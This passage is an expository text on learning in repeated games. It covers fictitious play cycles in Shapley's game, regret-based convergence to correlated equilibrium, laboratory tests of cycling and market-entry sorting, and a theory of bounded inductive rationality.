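Colin sees Rowena choose A in the first round, so he moves to B. By the end of round 3 he has chosen B twice and A once, so Rowena follows him to B. He stays there through round 7, when her four Bs outnumber her three As, and then moves to C. This time she needs seven rounds to follow him, because his Cs have to outnumber the six Bs he has played.

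Each run is longer than the one before because the evidence for a change has to outweigh a longer record. Eventually, each run lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, so a full cycle of six runs takes about ten times as long as the previous cycle. The share of rounds in which a player has made each choice therefore never settles. By round 45, Rowena has chosen C in 69 percent of rounds, but by round 118 she has chosen A in 64 percent.

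These players lose nothing by missing the equilibrium. In every round one of them earns 1 and the other earns 0, so their combined payoff is 1 a round, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium. Shapley thought that fictitious play could fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. Here Rowena wants to match Colin while he wants to stay ahead of her, but both want to avoid the three combinations that pay neither of them.

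If players give more weight to recent rounds, the runs stop growing and the cycle has a steady length. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins showed that average play then converges even though players keep cycling. They called this average the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon), after the path that the cycle follows. In Shapley's game the TASP is one third for each letter, the same as the equilibrium, so a researcher who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the players had learned to play the equilibrium.

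### Equilibrium with a shared signal

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found that simple learning rules can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium in every game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which action to take. Nobody can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's recommendation contains no information about the others' recommendations.

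In Shapley's game, suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among the six combinations in the cycle. If Rowena is told to play A, she knows that Colin is equally likely to have been told A or B. A and B each pay her 1/2 on average and C pays nothing, so she gains nothing by disobeying. If Colin is told to play A, Rowena has been told either A or C. A pays him 1/2 on average, and neither alternative pays more. Both earn an average of 1/2 a round, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

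In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that players can approach correlated equilibrium without a mediator if they all react to regret. After each round, a player calculates how much more they would have earned by taking another action every time they took their latest one. The player switches to that action with a probability proportional to the average gain over all rounds so far, and otherwise repeats the latest action.

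By round 14 in the table, Rowena has chosen B eleven times and earned 4 points from it. If she had chosen C each of those times, she would have earned 7. Her regret for not choosing C is 3 points over 14 rounds, or 0.21 per round, so she has some chance of switching to C. She has no regret for not choosing A. If both players follow this rule, the frequencies of the nine combinations approach the set of correlated equilibria, although they may keep moving within it.

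A player can calculate regret without knowing the opponent's payoffs. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015) uses "uncoupled" for learning rules that don't depend on the opponent's payoffs. He reports Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 finding that no deterministic uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. This is partly because a player's equilibrium mix can depend on the opponent's payoffs, as in the constant-sum games.

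Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium if they include random choices, which let players search all the possibilities. For example, players might try actions at random until everyone is playing a best reply, then stop switching. With ten players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, random choices would find it about once in 1,024 attempts. This guarantees equilibrium eventually, but gives little reason to expect it within a hundred rounds.

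Schipper proved that players would not want to use a rule that always reaches equilibrium, because a player who knows that the opponent uses one can gain by teaching the opponent. In the following game, Rowena chooses the row and her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bottom always gives Rowena 1 more than Top, so in equilibrium she plays Bottom, Colin plays Left and she earns 2. If she instead plays Top in every round, she looks to Colin like someone whose payoffs are higher from Top. A learning rule that reaches equilibrium in every game must lead him to play Right against such a person. His rule ignores her payoffs, so it also leads him to Right in this game, and Rowena earns 3. Convergence to equilibrium in every game is therefore not stable if players can choose how they learn. Schipper found exceptions for some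 classes of games with little strategic conflict, including games in which one outcome is best for everyone.

### Do people cycle?

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, looked for these cycles in the laboratory. Fixed pairs played one of two games 100 times. In both games, each player had three actions, and the only equilibrium was mixed. In one game, the players' interests were opposed, and learning theory predicts play will approach equilibrium. In the other, both players earned nothing if they chose the same action, and theory predicts play will keep cycling if the stakes are high enough. Each game had two versions, one with payoffs almost twice as high as the other. To discourage collusion, the experimenters told players only their own payoffs.

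Average play was close to equilibrium in all four conditions, but the choices also showed strong cycles. Players often chose the best reply to the opponent's last action, so some combinations of actions occurred far more often than they would have under independent randomisation. These cycles appeared even in the games where theory predicts they will die out, and by some measures they were as strong there as in the unstable games. The results fit a noisy form of fictitious play with a short memory better than the classical version, but Engle-Warnick and Hopkins concluded that no theory described them well.

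Average choice frequencies were a weak test of whether players reached equilibrium in this experiment. In the equilibrium of the unstable game, players choose the three actions 28, 33 and 39 percent of the time. Two players who cycle through the actions will choose each about 33 percent of the time, so people who never learn to randomise can easily appear to be near equilibrium.

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) designed games in which the averages would differ. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays 90 against rock, paper or scissors and nothing against itself, while the other three actions pay 20 against Dumb. In the unstable version, a win at rock-paper-scissors pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable version, a win pays 150 and a tie 60.

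In both versions, rock, paper and scissors each earn an average of 70 against an even mix of the three. If a share d of the opponents play Dumb and the rest divide evenly among rock, paper and scissors, Dumb earns 90(1 − d) and each of the others earns 70(1 − d) + 20d. These are equal when d is 1/2, so the equilibrium share of Dumb is 50 percent in both versions.

Learning theory predicts a difference because Dumb does well only when play of the other three actions is fairly even. Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors in the unstable version, Dumb earns 90 and each of the others earns 70. But if 70 percent of opponents play rock, 20 percent paper and 10 percent scissors, paper earns 102, which is more than Dumb earns. When learning settles down, play becomes more even and people turn to Dumb, but when it keeps cycling, some other action is always better and Dumb's share in the TASP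 is zero.

In 12 sessions, groups of 12 people played one version for up to 80 rounds, with a new random opponent each round. In half the sessions, points were worth two and a half times as much money. The last column of the table shows Cason and colleagues' statistical estimates of where play was heading, converted to percentages.

| Game | Pay | Dumb, whole session | Dumb, estimated long run |
|---|---|---|---|
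| Unstable | High | 26% | 22% |
| Unstable | Low | 37% | 35% |
| Stable | High | 38% | 37% |
| Stable | Low | 42% | 45% |

People chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay, as learning theory predicts. Nash equilibrium predicts no difference between the four conditions. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that higher pay will bring play closer to Nash equilibrium in both games, but in the unstable game higher pay moved play further away. Players' stated beliefs about their opponents also failed to settle in the unstable game with high pay. Those beliefs changed only 2 percent less from round to round in the second half of the sessions than in the first, compared with 20 to 27 percent less in the other conditions.

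But 22 percent is well above zero. People also tended to choose Dumb more often as the sessions went on, even in the unstable game, where learning theory predicts a decline. And when Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the data, they could not explain why the theory had predicted the right difference. Noisy fictitious play keeps cycling in the unstable game only if the precision parameter λ is above about 0.17. Their main estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.07, low enough that the equilibrium should have been stable. Players also appeared to give almost no weight to the payoffs they would have earned from other choices, which is the opposite of fictitious play.

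Other tests have given less support for cycling. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* describes an experiment that found no evidence of cycles, although average play was further from equilibrium in the unstable condition.

The most recent work studies the shape of the cycles rather than whether play converges. In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed six experimental conditions in which people chose a price or a location from a continuous range. They divided the range into between 10 and 100 intervals and measured how strongly play rotated between each pair of intervals. They compared this with the rotation that the replicator dynamics predicts, a model in which an action's share grows when it earns more than average.

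The replicator dynamics near a mixed equilibrium can be broken down into several basic cycles. A combination of these cycles was significantly related to actual play in all 60 analyses, ten for each condition. The cycle that theory predicts will dominate, a single wave moving round the whole range, was also significant in every analysis. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies had found similar agreement in 17 settings with discrete actions, including O'Neill's card game.

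This suggests that people's departures from a mixed equilibrium have a regular structure that can be calculated from the payoffs. It doesn't show how large the cycles are or how people learn, since other models of adjustment predict much the same structure. The very small p-values for fine divisions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the 4,950 pairs formed from 100 intervals all come from the same players and are not independent.

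### Who enters the market?

Learning theory predicts convergence in other games, and can sometimes predict which equilibrium people will reach. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, tested this with groups of six who repeatedly chose whether to enter a market. Staying out paid $8. If m people entered, each earned 8 + 2(2.1 − m) dollars, so a single entrant earned $10.20, two earned $8.20 each and three earned $6.20 each.

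Each of the 15 arrangements in which two people enter and four stay out is a Nash equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which everyone enters 22 percent of the time, and others in which only some people randomise. In earlier experiments with such games, the average number of entrants was close to equilibrium, but individuals did not follow any equilibrium.

Duffy and Hopkins proved that both reinforcement learning and noisy fictitious play lead to sorting, in which some players always enter and the rest always stay out (or nearly always, if choices are noisy). In the mixed equilibrium, each player expects an average of 1.1 others to enter, which makes entering worth exactly $8. If one player enters slightly more often, entering becomes worth less than $8 to the others. They enter less, which makes entering worth more than $8 to the first player, who enters still more often. This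 difference grows until the players have sorted themselves.

Nine groups played 100 rounds each under one of three conditions. With limited information, people saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were in a game with others. With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many people had entered. With full information, they also saw what each person had done.

Of the three groups with full information, one sorted perfectly from round 54 to the end, another from round 85 to the end, and the third only in rounds 63 to 69. Groups with limited information were close to sorting by the end. Duffy and Hopkins measured progress with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that here is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if the same two people make all the entries. In the last ten rounds, it averaged 0.62 with limited information, 0.50 with aggregate information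 and 0.65 with full information.

In this game, learning theory improves on equilibrium analysis by predicting which equilibria people will move toward, and people did move in that direction. But neither learning model predicts that seeing individual choices will speed up sorting. One explanation is that people use this information to establish themselves as entrants. In one group, three people competed for the two places, which reduced their pay to about $6.20 a round, until one gave up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of such teaching.

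*Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) applies the same reasoning to Arthur's bar problem. If people learn by reinforcement, they eventually divide into regulars who always go and others who almost never do. Arthur's simulated people, who kept switching between forecasts, never settled in this way. Both models predict attendance of around 60, so only individuals' behaviour can distinguish them.

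Learning can also settle outside Nash equilibrium if people never find out that another action would pay more. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) studies a game in which a sender of one of two types chooses In or Out. A sender who always has the same type and always chooses Out may never discover that In would pay more. If the sender's type changes from round to round, experience as one type can correct mistaken beliefs about the other. Theory therefore predicts that senders can keep choosing Out by mistake only when types are fixed, and the results supported this.

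### Rationality as a norm for learners

These learning rules are meant to describe, or at least approximate, how people learn. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead proposes a standard for how an agent with limited computing power ought to learn, without the logical omniscience that most formal theories assume.

Omniscience can lead to contradictions. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure payment and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it would choose, and would then prefer the other one. Games raise a similar problem, because each player tries to predict someone who is trying to predict them.

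In the theory, an agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a computer could evaluate within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it actually receives.
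- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The choice between the sure 1/2 and the other option shows how the conditions work together. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly 1/2. Because the payment always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only a limited number of times, and the agent's own estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so in the long run the agent must take the sure payment almost every time.

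An agent can meet these conditions by holding an auction among its hypotheses in each round. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each one regularly receives a small allowance so that it can be tested again. Such an agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the extra time is unavoidable. Their proof resembles Nachbar's result that a player who can predict a whole class of rules may have to use a rule outside it.

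They also proved a folk theorem for two such agents playing the same game repeatedly. If a pattern of play, even one with correlated choices, gives each player more than they could guarantee by sticking to one action, then some pair of rational agents will converge to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, any two agents that satisfy the conditions and consider at least the simplest hypotheses must each earn at least the guaranteed amount in the long run.

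In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of 0 by always defecting. Two rational agents may therefore end up cooperating in almost every round. In the stage game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, and both fictitious play and regret-based learning lead to it.

Cooperation can survive when tests of defection keep failing. With g = 0.5, a hypothesis might imply that defecting is best and earns 1.4. Mutual cooperation earns only 1, so the agent has to test the hypothesis again and again. If the partner also defects in each of those rounds, defecting earns 0 instead of 1.4, and the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis. The tests can become so rare that they hardly affect average earnings.

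In the folk theorem for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear punishment later, whereas agents in this theory aim only for the highest reward in the current round. This theory's theorem shows only that some pairs of agents will cooperate. Others will defect, and the theory doesn't determine which pairs will meet or how long they will take to settle. It therefore has the same weakness as the folk theorem as a way of predicting play, and it allows cooperation even where Nash equilibrium rules it out.

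Oesterheld and colleagues present their conditions as a norm and did not test them on people. The limits they have in mind also differ from human ones, since, as they note, dividing 1 by 17 is hard for most people but trivial for a computer. People learned to defect in Dal Bó's one-shot games, but this neither confirms nor contradicts the theory, because its conditions apply only in the limit of an endless sequence of decisions.
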